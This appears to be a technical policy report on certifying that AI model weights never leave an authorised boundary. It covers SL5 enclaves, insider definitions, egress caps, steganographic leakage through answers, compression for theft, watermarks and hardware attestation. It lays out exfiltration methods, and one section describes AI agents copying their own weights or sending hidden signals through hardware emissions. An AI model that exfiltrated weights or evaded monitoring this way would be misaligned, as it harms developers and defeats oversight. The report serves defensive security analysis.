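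A courier who delivers 5.6 terabytes on drives in 12 hours matches a network link of about one billion bits per second, but the long wait between deliveries makes distributed training difficult. If a training step takes 30 seconds, an ordinary run exchanges gradients 2,880 times a day, while a daily courier allows one exchange. Each site would have to train alone for thousands of steps, drifting away from the others, before the results could be combined. The draft acknowledges that distributed training may prove infeasible under its rule. The only workaround it suggests is reinforcement learning with a daily exchange of gradients on physical media, which it calls speculative.

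Some kinds of training would be affected less. Five enclaves could each train one specialised variant of a model for later merging, as in the K2 Team's method. Drives would then need to move only at the start and the end. Reinforcement learning is an intermediate case. Enclaves that generate a model's attempts could send them back as text, which is far smaller than the weights, but their own copies of the weights would be hours or days old, whereas new weights can arrive in about a second inside one data centre.

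The alternative is to build one facility large enough for the entire run. The draft does not estimate the cost of either choice. Every courier trip also puts more covered material outside an enclave, because the gradients being carried would help anyone who already has an older checkpoint.

The rule might change, because it rests on doubt that anyone can secure a long-distance link against the most capable states, even with several encryption devices in series. Thiergart and colleagues ask for evidence either way. A web copy of their draft, hosted outside the task force's site and marked as updated on 4 June 2026, is still version 0.1, and its *Open Questions* page still includes distributed training, so the March text is probably current.

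### A cloud provider's staff and executives

Few developers could keep all their weights in their own buildings. Anthropic sells access to its Claude models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and in late 2025 this led to a public argument over whether the company was meeting its security commitment.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set out its rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. For models that needed the policy's "ASL-3" security standard, Anthropic committed to evaluating whether its measures made it "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The attackers in scope included corporate espionage teams and internal employees, but not sophisticated insiders, whom the policy defined as people who have standing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access.

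In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Habryka (2025) argued that a cloud provider's espionage team could defeat those protections. With an executive's backing, the team could alter access logs or redirect a new Claude server to a machine it controlled, then extract the weights. Habryka took "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic. Under that definition, the provider's team would be an outside attacker that Anthropic had promised to resist.

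His evidence was indirect. Claude was available in many regions, so he inferred that its weights were in ordinary data centres. He also cited Anthropic's report on confidential inference, which describes protections that were mostly not standard in data centres. He had no evidence that anyone had tried such a theft, and he put the chance that any of the three companies would attempt one within a year at about 6%.

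Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections to all deployment environments, including cloud environments, and had made no exceptions. He said he could not discuss specific partnerships. Holden Karnofsky, also at Anthropic, wrote instead that Habryka's scenario was out of scope because an update of 14 May had excluded sophisticated insiders. He thought it natural to count people at partner companies as insiders, citing a definition from the US government's cybersecurity agency.

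Habryka estimated that this definition would take in 2,000 to 3,000 people, when he had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorised access to the weights. Habryka was counting people who could get at the machines, while Karnofsky was counting people with permission to access the weights. Karnofsky later confirmed this, and added that he did not know why the policy referred to access to systems. The commitment changes with the meaning of "insider":

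- If insiders are Anthropic's own staff, everyone at the cloud provider is an outsider, and the policy covers an espionage team there.
- If insiders are all the people with access to systems that process the weights, the policy excludes many of the provider's technicians and possibly its executives.
- If insiders are people with permission to access the weights, wherever they work, the policy excludes a few people at the provider and covers the rest.

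Karnofsky settled on the last of these. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against partners' employees who could touch the machines but had no permission to access the weights, though he said he did not know every detail of how it had vetted its partners' controls. The policy's wording is ambiguous. The definition mentions access to systems, which would fit a provider's technician, but the list of attackers refers to "internal employees", which suggests Anthropic's own.

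Better wording would not have settled the factual question of whether a cloud provider's staff can access customers' data. One participant pointed out that Amazon designs its servers so that its own staff cannot, and that the security firm NCC Group had found no gaps in that design. Habryka replied that attackers with unlimited physical access to hardware have a long record of success.

Anthropic has since replaced the disputed version of the policy with one that Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call its most significant update yet. A certifier could avoid the same argument by naming roles at the provider instead of using the word "insider". These could include technicians who enter the machine halls, administrators, staff who assign servers to customers, and executives who can give all of them orders. For each role, the certificate would state whether those people are allowed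 to read the weights and whether the examiner tested if they could.

### Weights in a customer's or government's data centre

Some customers insist on running a model on machines they control, and some governments want the model to stay inside the country. The developer can set terms in a contract, but cannot enforce them by technical means once the customer can read the weights.

*A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the Weight Custody Manifest, a proposal from the confidential computing company OPAQUE for keeping developers in control of weights on customers' machines. The customer receives encrypted weights, and the developer specifies the conditions for unlocking them. The customer's machine sends evidence of its hardware and software to a key broker, a program that holds the decryption key. If the evidence matches the developer's conditions,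 the broker releases the key only to the running program that the evidence covers; otherwise, the weights stay encrypted.

If this works, the customer's building is an authorised place to store and use the weights, but the customer's staff are not authorised to read them. The public evidence so far is thin. OPAQUE says that it ran the exchange on real NVIDIA, AMD and Intel hardware, but Pogorelec notes that its public demonstration uses synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 public tests check the procedure's logic but skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. The broker also cannot tell when a valid signature was made with a key extracted from a chip. The developer can withdraw access later, which stops further unlocking but does not affect weights already copied in readable form.

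A government may refuse these terms because it wants to inspect everything that runs in its own facilities. Its staff would then be on the list of readers. The developer could still get a certificate for its own sites, but the certificate would have to explicitly exclude the government's copy. Otherwise, anyone relying on it would reasonably assume that it covered all copies of the model.

### An encrypted copy held outside

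Suppose a thief copies an encrypted backup but not the key. If the encryption is sound, no usable copy of the weights has left the boundary, so this is not yet exfiltration.

The theft of an encrypted copy of the weights could become exfiltration later, even if the thief takes no more of the weights. The thief can keep the file for years and wait for an employee to leak the key or for someone to find a flaw in the encryption. Changing the key on the developer's own copies would not help, since the old key still opens the stolen copy. The developer would have to destroy every copy of the old key and hope that nobody had already taken one.

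A certifier should therefore count encrypted copies as covered objects and record who has ever held their keys. The SL5 draft also does not rely on encryption alone. It requires physical safeguards for encrypted drives, and hardened and alarmed conduits for all enclave traffic that leaves a Red Zone, even if that traffic is encrypted. The usual rules for secure government facilities require these conduits only for unencrypted traffic.

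### A retired model on a backup

A model's weights still work after its developer stops serving it. If the certificate covers only models in service, the developer could move a retired model to cheap storage with weaker protection and remain compliant. A thief might then get a model only slightly worse than the current one, perhaps even the checkpoint from which the developer trained the current one.

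A retired model loses value as better ones come out, and guarding every old backup forever would be wasteful. A certificate could set conditions for removing a model from the list of protected models, for example after publication, after verified destruction of all copies, or once an outside body agrees that equally capable models are freely available. Under the SL5 draft, the developer sets the thresholds, so it could remove a model from protection by raising them. An examiner would at least want a dated record of each change and the reason for it.

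Destruction of model weights is hard to verify when a backup system has copied them automatically for several years. If the developer encrypted every backup from the start, it can destroy the keys instead of finding each tape, and the examiner has to account for only a few keys.

### An AI agent with permission to read

AI agents are models that carry out tasks by running programs and using tools. A developer might give an agent permission to read weights to debug a training run or study how a model works. If the agent copies the weights somewhere else, it has used legitimate access for an operation that nobody approved, as a dishonest employee might. It may do so because an attacker has planted instructions in its input, or because training gave it an aim its developer did not intend.

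Thiergart and colleagues treat such models, including those that try to exfiltrate their own weights, as a distinct kind of insider threat. Their draft has no measures specific to this threat, though they expect defences against state attackers to cover much of it. One reason they give for shielding the racks inside an enclave is that an advanced model might send hidden messages by varying its hardware's electromagnetic emissions.

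Their layout avoids part of the problem by keeping AI-run experiments outside the enclaves. The agent's weights produce each instruction inside an enclave, but the instruction runs on a confined machine elsewhere, so the agent can't read the weights it runs on. This protection weakens if the agent writes code that later runs inside an enclave, because the review and signing process then has to catch anything harmful in it.

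AI agents are also harder to name on an access list than people. The same model can run as thousands of agents at once, each with different instructions and tools, and some can start further agents. Permission for "the model" would therefore be far too broad. A developer would need to grant permission to one running program, for one task and a limited time, and decide whether any agents that program starts inherit it. A two-person rule for approving transfers also gives less protection if both approvers are copies of one model, because an attacker who has found a way to fool the first can probably fool the second.

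## Turning the claim into a limit on what can leave

A developer cannot directly show that its weights never left the authorised boundary. Copying a file does not change the original, so finding the weights where they belong does not rule out copies elsewhere. An examiner cannot search everywhere a copy might be. Logs help, but a skilled intruder may have altered them or used a route that nobody logged.

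An examiner can, however, measure how much data got out. The smallest usable copy is the fewest bits from which someone outside could rebuild a model worth having. If fewer bits than that got out during a stated period, no usable copy did, whatever method the thief used. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a data centre that lets out only 10 GB, so an attacker cannot have taken more than 10 GB of anything from it.

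This approach works without anyone having to recognise the weights in the traffic. A thief can encrypt or disguise them, but they still take up space. An egress limit caps how much data can leave a protected area in a given time, which keeps the total too small to contain the weights.

### What the argument takes for granted

The claim to test is an inequality:

data that left before the period + data that left during it < size of the smallest usable copy

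To rely on the limit, an examiner has to count every outgoing channel, know the size of the smallest usable copy, and know what was already outside the authorised boundary at the start. Each of these requirements faces a serious objection.

A cap on the internet connection does not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a portable drive or sending a failed disk that holds them back to its manufacturer. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) lists several other routes, including developers' build machines, backup services and side channels. A side channel is an unintended signal, such as the timing of messages. A compromised server could delay some answers slightly, and an accomplice could read the delays as ones and zeros, while the byte counter registers nothing unusual. An examiner cannot be certain of having found every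 channel, but can be much more confident about a sealed room with one cable than about a company network with thousands of connections.

The size of the smallest usable copy is harder still to estimate, because research can only push the estimate down. Rebuilding a good model from 60 GB proves that 60 GB is enough, but nobody knows how to prove that 30 GB is too little. The size also depends on what the thief wants, since a model that has lost most of its general knowledge might still write good malware.

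The size of the smallest usable copy also depends on what the thief already has. A thief with last month's checkpoint needs only the changes since then. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues describe a worse case, in which an attacker copies an encrypted backup and then needs only the key. The key is about 32 bytes, which is too small for any practical egress limit to block.

A cap on outbound data installed in March cannot reveal a copy made in January. Partial copies also add up. If the smallest usable copy is 10 GB and a developer lets out 6 GB a year, a certifier could truthfully report in each of two years that less than 10 GB left, although 12 GB left in total. The count therefore has to start when the weights are created.

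A certificate could address some of this by stating which channels the examiner counted, what copy size they assumed, and when that size was estimated. Readers could then check whether newer compression research had made that estimate out of date.

### A cap built into the hardware

The SL5 draft puts this idea into a control called SC-7(10), "Prevent Exfiltration". NIST's general text for the control requires an organisation to prevent information from leaving without permission, and to run exfiltration tests as often as it decides. Thiergart and colleagues meet this requirement mainly with the hardware cap on each Weight Enclave. An intruder who takes over a machine can change limits set in its software, but the hardware cap still holds, so the draft relies on it even when every other defence fails and nobody notices the attack.

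The control assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs that need to cross the boundary. Where they are not, the draft requires other controls. It suggests several ways to keep the outputs small:

- Machines that need a lot of data from the model can sit inside the enclave.
- The enclave can remove a model's intermediate reasoning and send out only the answer.
- It can combine many results into a summary.
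- The model can send out a short plan for an experiment, which a less capable model outside then carries out.

Under the draft, each organisation sets its own numerical cap, based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects, so that a theft would take unacceptably long. It also decides what counts as unacceptably long and how often to test. Two companies could both meet SC-7(10) with caps that differ a thousandfold, so a reader would learn very little from a certificate that merely cited the control.

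The argument also has to cover the encrypted drives that carry larger transfers. If drives holding terabytes leave an enclave every week, the claim depends on the encryption, the couriers and the custody of the keys, no matter how slow the cable is.

Anthropic already uses egress limits, though the version it has described is less strict. When it announced its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, Anthropic said that it limits the rate of outbound network traffic and that its systems can block suspicious traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. It expected to lower the limits over time until even an attacker who had compromised much of its systems would struggle to get the weights out before someone noticed. It also said that introducing the controls had forced it to understand how data flows out of its systems. That knowledge would help an examiner list the routes by which data can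 leave.

Anthropic's accompanying report lists egress controls among measures against non-state attackers, along with two-party authorisation and controls on the software that staff can run. In the report, Anthropic reserves the right to change its measures.

If the hard cap on an exit is low enough, an examiner can say that a usable copy of the weights could not have left through it. If the exit instead has a looser limit and an alarm, the examiner can only say that a theft would probably have set off the alarm, and the strength of that claim depends on how well the alarm works.

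### Looking for weights hidden in answers

A company that serves the public cannot reduce its output to a very small amount of data. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues note that providers often let hundreds of gigabytes a day leave their data centres. A thief who controls a model server could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers, and an accomplice posing as a customer could collect them. Hiding data this way is called steganography.

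Their defence uses the fact that a model's answers are almost reproducible. For each token, the model calculates a probability for every candidate, and the serving software picks one at random. It derives this randomness from a starting number called a seed. Anyone with the same model, question and seed should get nearly the same answer, and hidden data would show up as a difference. The check has four steps:

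1. A gateway between the model servers and the customers logs every question, answer and seed.
2. A separate verification server takes a random sample of the logged answers.
3. It runs a trusted copy of the model over each question and answer together, and works out which token the seed should have selected at each position.
4. It scores how plausible each actual token is, and flags the implausible ones for the security team.

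The third step takes much less computing time than writing a new answer. Because the verifier already has the whole text, it can process all the positions at once instead of producing one token after another.

The scores are necessary because honest answers vary a little. Chips may add the same numbers in a different order between runs, which changes the rounding and occasionally changes which token the model outputs. In the experiments, this affected about 2% of tokens.

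A careful thief can hide data only in this leftover freedom, by choosing among the tokens the verifier would accept. If the verifier would accept *k* tokens at a given position, the choice carries at most log₂ *k* bits, which is one bit for two tokens and none for a single token. Adding this up over an answer gives an upper limit on the hidden data, even for hiding methods that nobody has thought of yet.

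Rinberg and colleagues tested four open models, with 3 to 30 billion parameters, on 500 prompts from real conversations. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the amount of data a thief could hide in the output fell below 0.5% of what they could send by choosing every token freely, so the theft would take more than 200 times as long.

That is a strong result for a check that requires few changes to the serving software, but the 0.5% may not apply to a frontier service. Kimi K3 is about 90 times larger than the largest model tested. The prompts came from ordinary users, and the researchers acknowledge that an attacker could search for prompts that leave more freedom. They also tested only standard generation, while many services speed it up by having a small model draft tokens for the large one to accept or reject. Some versions of this technique would leave more room for hidden data.

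The 200-fold slowdown also somewhat overstates the defence's benefit, because it is measured against a thief who fills every answer with nothing but weights, which simple filters might catch. Against a thief who already has to write natural-looking text, the slowdown would be smaller, perhaps some tens of times.

The paper gives the false-alarm rate as below 1 in 100 in its abstract but as 1 in 10,000 in its list of contributions. For a service that produces billions of tokens a day, the difference could determine whether a security team can use the check.

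The limit holds only under these assumptions:

| Assumption | What a thief could do if it is false |
|---|---|
| The gateway logs every answer correctly, and nobody can alter the logs. | Send weights in unlogged answers, or log an innocent answer in place of the real one. |
| The verification server runs honest code. | Make it approve everything. |
| The thief cannot predict or influence the sample. | Put the weights in answers that nobody will check. |
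| The thief cannot choose the seeds. | Encode data in the choice of seed, so that every answer looks normal. |
| The verification server is not itself a way out. | Steal the weights from there, since it holds a copy. |
| There are no side channels, and nobody carries off the hardware. | Use a route that the check does not cover. |

The paper is not entirely clear about who can choose the seeds. Its general threat model allows outside attackers to choose them, but an appendix says the guarantees get much weaker if they can. A service relying on the scheme would need to stop customers from setting their own seeds.

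A certifier would still find these assumptions easier to examine than a whole serving fleet. The gateway and a few verification servers can run simple code that rarely changes. The verification servers need to send out little more than a pass or a fail, so their output can be capped very strictly.

Random sampling also reduces the number of messages that need checking. If 1% of messages carry hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of about 12,500 has the same chance of including at least 100. The security team would want more than one, because messages without hidden data sometimes look suspicious too.

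The scheme detects hidden data but does not stop it from leaving. A developer could hold each answer until it passes the check, which would slow the service. Alternatively, it could check answers after sending them and restrict the accounts and machines involved in any that fail, but some of the weights may already have left by then.

### How small a usable copy can get

Developers normally compress a model to make it cheaper to run, which limits how far they can compress it. A thief does not have this limit and can accept a badly damaged copy, then use a lot of computing power to repair it. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference this makes. They replaced small groups of weights with the closest match from a table of typical patterns, rebuilt the model from the table, and trained it further to recover what it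 had lost.

Their main test was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, on which guessing scores about 25%. They used two small open models from Alibaba, whose weights take 16 bits each before compression:

| Model | Bits per weight | Reduction from 16 bits | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 | None | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4 |
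| Qwen2-7B | 16 | None | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2 |
| | 1.5 | 11-fold | 48.5 |

Brown and colleagues describe the result at 1.15 bits as 16-fold compression, although 16 divided by 1.15 is about 14. The smaller model lost only 1.6 points. The repair used a billion tokens of training text, about 0.01% of the amount used to train the original model. Random weights put through the same repair scored no better than guessing, so the ability came from the compressed copy.

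The damage was greater when measured by how well the model predicted ordinary web text. The repaired model gave the correct next token about a third less probability than the original did. A thief might accept that loss, but the abstract's phrase "minimal trade-offs" understates it.

The larger model did worse. It lost 22 points at 1.5 bits and still lost 5 at 3 bits. But it had only a twentieth as much repair training, so the table does not show whether larger models are harder to compress.

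The abstract claims compression of up to 100-fold, and the paper suggests that 160-fold may be possible for Llama-3-70B, Meta's 70-billion-parameter model. The evidence for these figures is much weaker. The researchers measured the average error in the compressed weights and found that it stayed very low down to 0.1 bits per weight, but they did not run full tests of whether the model still worked. A model can have a low average error and still work badly, because some weights matter much more than others. The average error tended to fall as models got larger, which is a reason to worry about frontier models, but nobody has published a working frontier model rebuilt from weights compressed 100-fold.

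All these ratios depend on the starting precision. At 1.15 bits per weight, Kimi K3 would fill about 400 GB. That is a 14-fold reduction from its 5.6 TB at 16 bits, but only four-fold from the 1.56 TB of the published four-bit files. Dividing the size of the published files by 16 would give about 98 GB, or 0.28 bits per weight, well below anything the 16-fold result supports. An examiner should therefore state the smallest usable copy in bits per weight or in gigabytes, not as a ratio.

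For a certificate, it seems reasonable to treat about one bit per weight as demonstrated on a small model, and 100-fold compression as something a cautious defender should plan for.

### How long a theft would take

Brown and colleagues estimate the length of a theft in days as

*T* = (*M* × *c*) / (*E* × *N* × *s*)

where *M* is the size of the model in bits, *E* is the data each user receives per day, *N* is the number of accounts the thief controls, and *s* is the share of that data that can carry hidden weights. The formula is easy to misread because the paper calls *c* the compression ratio. A reader who entered 32 for 32-fold compression would conclude that compression makes a theft slower. The researchers enter it as a fraction, 1/32, so the time falls as compression improves.

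In their model of a text-only service, stealing 1.8 trillion weights at 16 bits each would take 6,000 days, or about 190 days with 32-fold compression. If each user also received one image a day, the theft would take about 118 days without compression and less than four days with it. Adding images therefore shortens the theft more than compression does. Brown and colleagues suggest separating the servers that hold the language model from those that send finished images and audio to users, so that the link out of the language model's servers only has to carry text.

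A simpler example combines their findings with the verification scheme. Suppose a model has 1 TB of weights, stored at 16 bits each, and the service sends out 1,000 GB a day. A thief who could fill all of that output with weights would finish in a day. If verification limits hidden data to 0.5% of the output, the thief can send at most 5 GB a day, and the full terabyte takes 200 days. If a 16-fold smaller copy is good enough, the thief needs only 62.5 GB, which takes 12.5 days. A 100-fold smaller copy is 10 GB and takes 2 days.

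Someone may also notice the intrusion in the meantime. If the chance of this is *p* each day, the thief's chance of finishing undetected is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself once for each day, or (1 − *p*)^*T*. The last column assumes a 1% chance of detection per day:

| Copy the thief needs | Hidden data per day | Time needed | Thief's chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 GB | 1,000 GB (no verification) | 1 day | 99% |
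| 1,000 GB | 5 GB | 200 days | 13% |
| 62.5 GB (16-fold smaller) | 5 GB | 12.5 days | 88% |
| 10 GB (100-fold smaller) | 5 GB | 2 days | 98% |

Verification makes the theft 200 times slower, but compression removes most of that slowdown. To hold the thief's chance of finishing undetected at 13%, the defender would need about a 15% chance of detection each day if the theft takes 12.5 days, and about 63% if it takes two.

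The 1% is only an illustration. Brown and colleagues assume a 0.1% daily chance of detection, because attackers would adjust their activity to stay hidden, and at that rate even the 200-day theft succeeds 82% of the time. They also acknowledge that their formula understates the risk of detection for fast thefts, because it keeps the daily chance the same however much the thief sends, when a burst of activity would be easier to spot. Compressing the weights on a compromised server also takes computing power, which a defender might notice.

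Rinberg and colleagues point out that a theft lasting months or years may not be worth finishing, because the model will be out of date by then. A 200-day theft might be slow enough for this to apply, but a 12-day theft would not, and it would leave the security team very little time to respond.

### A cap that would hold for a year

The calculation also works in reverse. If a cautious developer assumes that 10 GB is enough for a usable copy and wants to keep that much from leaving within a year, the cap is 10 GB divided by 365 days, or about 27 MB a day. This is roughly 2,500 bits per second, the speed of a 1980s telephone modem. The cap has to cover all outgoing data, because the argument assumes that any outgoing bit could be part of the weights.

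A public service could not operate under this cap. Brown and colleagues assume 100 million daily users who each receive about ten pages of text, or 240,000 bits. That comes to 3 TB a day, about 110,000 times the cap. At the same rate of use, the cap of 27 MB a day would serve about 900 people.

If the developer also verifies the model's answers, and trusts that at most 0.5% of the output can carry hidden data, it can let out 200 times as much, about 5.5 GB a day. This would serve around 180,000 people, far short of 100 million. The guarantee would also depend on all the assumptions behind verification.

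The other way to narrow the gap is to make the legitimate output smaller. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, which shares its lead author and an Anthropic co-author with the verification paper, examines how far a developer could compress a model's answers. In the basic method, the sender and receiver run the same language model, which predicts each token before it arrives. A token the model gave a probability of one half takes one bit to send, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 takes about ten. Answers from a language model are very predictable, so they compress well. Weights are generally harder to compress, so a defender who compresses all the text can lower the cap on all outgoing data.

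The last column applies the paper's results to the 3 TB a day:

| Method | Compressed size as a share of the original | Daily output |
|---|---|---|
| Exact compression with a general model | 0.18 | 540 GB |
| Exact compression with models tuned to each topic | 0.09 | 270 GB |
| Rewriting the answer more briefly, then compressing it | 0.03 to 0.04 | 90 to 120 GB |
| Sending ten yes-or-no answers | 0.0006 to 0.004 | 1.8 to 12 GB |

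These daily totals are rough and probably too high. The researchers measured the original text in tokens, which take fewer bits than the letters Brown and colleagues used. But even half the lowest figure would be more than 30 times the cap.

The last method works like the game Twenty Questions. A small model outside the strict limit drafts a solution, asks a large model inside it ten yes-or-no questions, and then revises the solution using the answers. Only those ten answers, one bit each, have to cross the boundary. Under the 27 MB cap, the large model could help with about 22 million problems a day this way.

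The results are less impressive than the compression. Among problems that the small model had got wrong and the large one could solve, ten answers from the large model fixed between 23% and 72% on easier tests, and between 7% and 38% on harder ones. On the easier tests, the small model did almost as well when it answered its own questions, which suggests that much of the gain came from reconsidering the problem. The large model also had access to the correct solution while it answered, which it would not have for a real customer's problem. Nobody has tested the method on open-ended requests such as drafting a letter.

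Exact compression also requires the sender's and receiver's models to calculate identical probabilities, and the rounding differences that complicate verification can prevent the receiver from decoding the text. Rinberg and colleagues warn in this 2026 paper that a thief could use the same techniques to fit more stolen information into each bit.

They propose a layered design in which the strongest model sends out only yes-or-no answers and a weaker gateway model writes the full text for customers. The gateway would have a looser limit, but a thief who stole it would get only the weaker model. Customers might not accept the loss of quality.

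For now, a year-long hard cap looks feasible mainly for models that a company uses internally. At 27 MB a day, an enclave could send out about four and a half million words of plain text. That is plenty for researchers who read summaries of results, but not for a fleet of AI agents whose every step has to leave the enclave.

### Marking the weights in case they leave

Since any limit may fail, Brown and colleagues also tried changing the weights themselves. Training a model to be harder to compress added only 3% to 10% to the cost of compressing it. They then tried rearranging the weights at intervals, without changing what the model does, so that pieces stolen at different times would not fit together, but they found that an attacker could realign the pieces.

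The forensic watermark did better. It is a hidden label in the weights that records where and when the developer made each copy. If the model turns up somewhere else, the developer can read the label to learn which data centre it came from. This narrows the search for the weakness.

The researchers encoded a 128-bit label with an error-correcting code, so they could recover it even if some bits changed, and spread it over randomly chosen weights in one layer of a small model. Adding the label took a tenth of a second on one GPU. They then fine-tuned the model on 1.2 million tokens, as a thief might. Less than 3% of the coded bits changed, and the researchers recovered the whole label without error.

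They did not test whether a thief who knew about the watermark could remove it. They also report no test of whether the watermark survives their own compression method, even though a thief trying to get past an egress limit would most likely take a heavily compressed copy.

A watermark could help disprove a claim that the weights stayed inside the boundary, but it would not support one. A marked copy found elsewhere would be good evidence that the boundary had failed, and a certificate could require the developer to report such a find. However, the developer needs the stolen weights to read the watermark, and a thief who runs the model in private or shares only its answers never has to release them.

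## What hardware attestation can and cannot show

Encryption makes stolen weights useless without the key, even if a thief gets past the egress limit and copies all of them. Methods exist for computing on encrypted data, but they are not yet practical for large models, so the weights have to be decrypted somewhere for the model to run. Confidential computing tries to confine the decrypted weights to hardware areas whose software an outsider can check.

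*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic, explains how a developer could serve a model this way. The paper is a reference design, and Anthropic described the work as early research in the post announcing it, *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025). The design assumes an attacker who controls every machine and network outside the protected area, including the operating system of the server that runs the model.

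### How a server gets the key

The developer encrypts the finished weights and can then leave the file in ordinary cloud storage. A separate key server holds the decryption key. When a machine starts up to run the model, it goes through six steps:

1. **Identity.** The chip already contains a private signing key from the factory, and the maker has certified the matching public key. On NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators, no software or firmware can read the private key, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*.
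2. **Measurement.** As the machine starts, it calculates a hash of each layer of software, from the firmware up to the program that will handle the weights. Changing a single byte of any layer would change its hash.
3. **Report.** The program creates a temporary pair of keys. The hardware then signs a report containing the hashes and the temporary public key.
4. **Comparison.** The key server checks the signature and compares the hashes with reference values, which are the hashes of the software versions it accepts.
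5. **Key release.** If everything matches, the key server encrypts the decryption key with the temporary public key and sends it back. Only the program that made the report can open the reply. An attacker who resends an old report gets a reply they cannot read.
6. **Decryption.** The program copies in the encrypted weights and decrypts them inside the protected area.

The program in the protected area is a small loader that decrypts the weights, passes them to the accelerator and returns the results. It contains no secrets and works with many models, so it rarely has to change. Anthropic's own version leaves most of the serving software outside the protected area, where engineers can update it often without affecting the hashes.

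The accelerator must also be part of the protected area, which is harder. Some accelerators can decrypt the data themselves or receive it over an encrypted link from a protected program on the main processor. With others, the system reserves the accelerator for that program and sends the weights across unencrypted, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe as "not airtight". In 2025, Anthropic said not all accelerators fully supported confidential computing. It planned to rely on its cloud providers for physical security and for the software that separates one customer's virtual machines from another's.

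### A question about 32 bytes

With this exchange, an examiner can address much of the question about the weights by looking at their decryption key, which is typically 32 bytes long. The examiner can ask who controls the key, which machines have received it and when.

If the key server is the only source of the decryption key, its log lists every machine that could have decrypted the weights. An examiner could compare the log with the developer's inventory and ask about any machine that appears in only one. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the key. For particularly risky models, they suggest keeping the key server offline except when a machine needs to load the weights.

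No practical egress limit can stop someone from copying the key out, so the developer has to guard it as carefully as a software publisher guards its signing key.

### The argument for a certificate

Supporters of confidential computing could offer a certifier this argument:

1. Outside attested chips, the weights exist only in encrypted form.
2. The decryption keys go only to attested chips.
3. Therefore, there is no readable copy anywhere else.

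Model weights are unreadable outside the authorised boundary if every copy there is encrypted and only attested chips can decrypt them, assuming the encryption is sound and the chips do not release what they decrypt. Attestation is good evidence that only those chips can decrypt the weights, but it is almost no evidence that every outside copy is encrypted. That premise is nearly the same as the conclusion, since anyone who could confirm it would already have confirmed that no outside copy was readable. An attestation report describes one machine at one moment, so it cannot rule out an unencrypted copy on a hard drive elsewhere.

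A developer can support the first premise with the history of the weights. If the weights were created inside attested hardware, and every program that ever ran there could only write them out encrypted, then the original and all copies descended from it were protected. This works like a proof by induction. Attestation helps establish the step from one copy to the next because it identifies the programs that ran, but the starting point depends on where the developer trained the model.

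### Checkpoints and copies made before encryption

Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave training and backups out of their design, and they warn that an insecure backup could defeat it. A developer would normally encrypt the model once training ends, so until then readable weights exist outside the protected area.

Suppose a developer finishes training on Monday and encrypts the weights on Friday. On Wednesday, an engineer copies a late checkpoint to another machine for a test and forgets to delete it. Every attestation report from Friday onwards could be valid, and the key server's log complete, while a readable copy of a nearly finished model remains on the test machine.

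The paper offers two remedies. In the first, the developer secures the training machines as well as possible, encrypts the weights, and then destroys every readable copy. An examiner then has to rely on the developer's records of which copies existed. The second, stronger remedy is to train the model inside protected hardware and encrypt the weights before they leave it. For models that need RAND's SL4 or SL5, the paper suggests that even the developer might not have direct access to the weights.

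Training inside protected hardware is much less developed than inference. Gekker and colleagues note that current work focuses mainly on inference, although training pipelines contain equally sensitive material, including checkpoints that represent months of computing. Training code also changes constantly, and every approved change needs a new reference value. In reinforcement learning, each serving machine would have to pass attestation before it first receives weights, and every later delivery would have to be encrypted.

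### Whoever controls the key server

An attacker who can change the rules for releasing the decryption key can get encrypted weights without defeating the chip, even when the attestation system works as designed. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an attacker who takes over a developer's administrator account at Amazon. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in storage, edits the key policy to give themselves permission and decrypts the file.

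The authors compare three places to run the key server:

| Location | Advantage | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's key service, in the developer's account | It is the most convenient option and may support attestation already. | Someone who takes over the account can edit the policy. The provider could also bypass it. |
| A machine that belongs to the developer | An attacker in the cloud account cannot edit the policy. | The developer has to protect the keys, secure an outside connection and check attestation reports correctly, all of which are difficult. |
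| Inside the protected area itself | The key is created there and never leaves. | Some current systems have no permanent storage there, so the key server may have to run without interruption. |

They think that meeting RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5 effectively means using the third option. They also advise against using one key for too many copies of the model, because anyone who obtained that key could decrypt them all.

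This design mainly protects the developer's weights from other people, but a regulator or rival state relying on a certificate may not trust the developer either. If the developer writes the release policy, it can approve a program that exports the weights, or change the policy and decrypt them itself. A certifier could require an outside party to approve every policy change, or to run a second key server whose agreement is also needed. Anthropic says it is exploring arrangements in which other parties check the trusted code and manage independent key servers. Such arrangements would make the certificate more credible, but a fault at the outside party could then take the model offline.

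### Approved software can still leak

A matching hash shows that a machine loaded the approved program, but not that the program is safe. If the loader has a bug that lets an attacker read its memory, every machine running it will still produce a valid report and receive the key.

Since the loader is small, outsiders can realistically inspect its source code. They also need to know that the program on the machine came from that code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a reproducible build, in which several parties compile the same source separately and check that they get identical programs. Without this check, an attacker who controls the build machine could add a leak that does not appear in the source.

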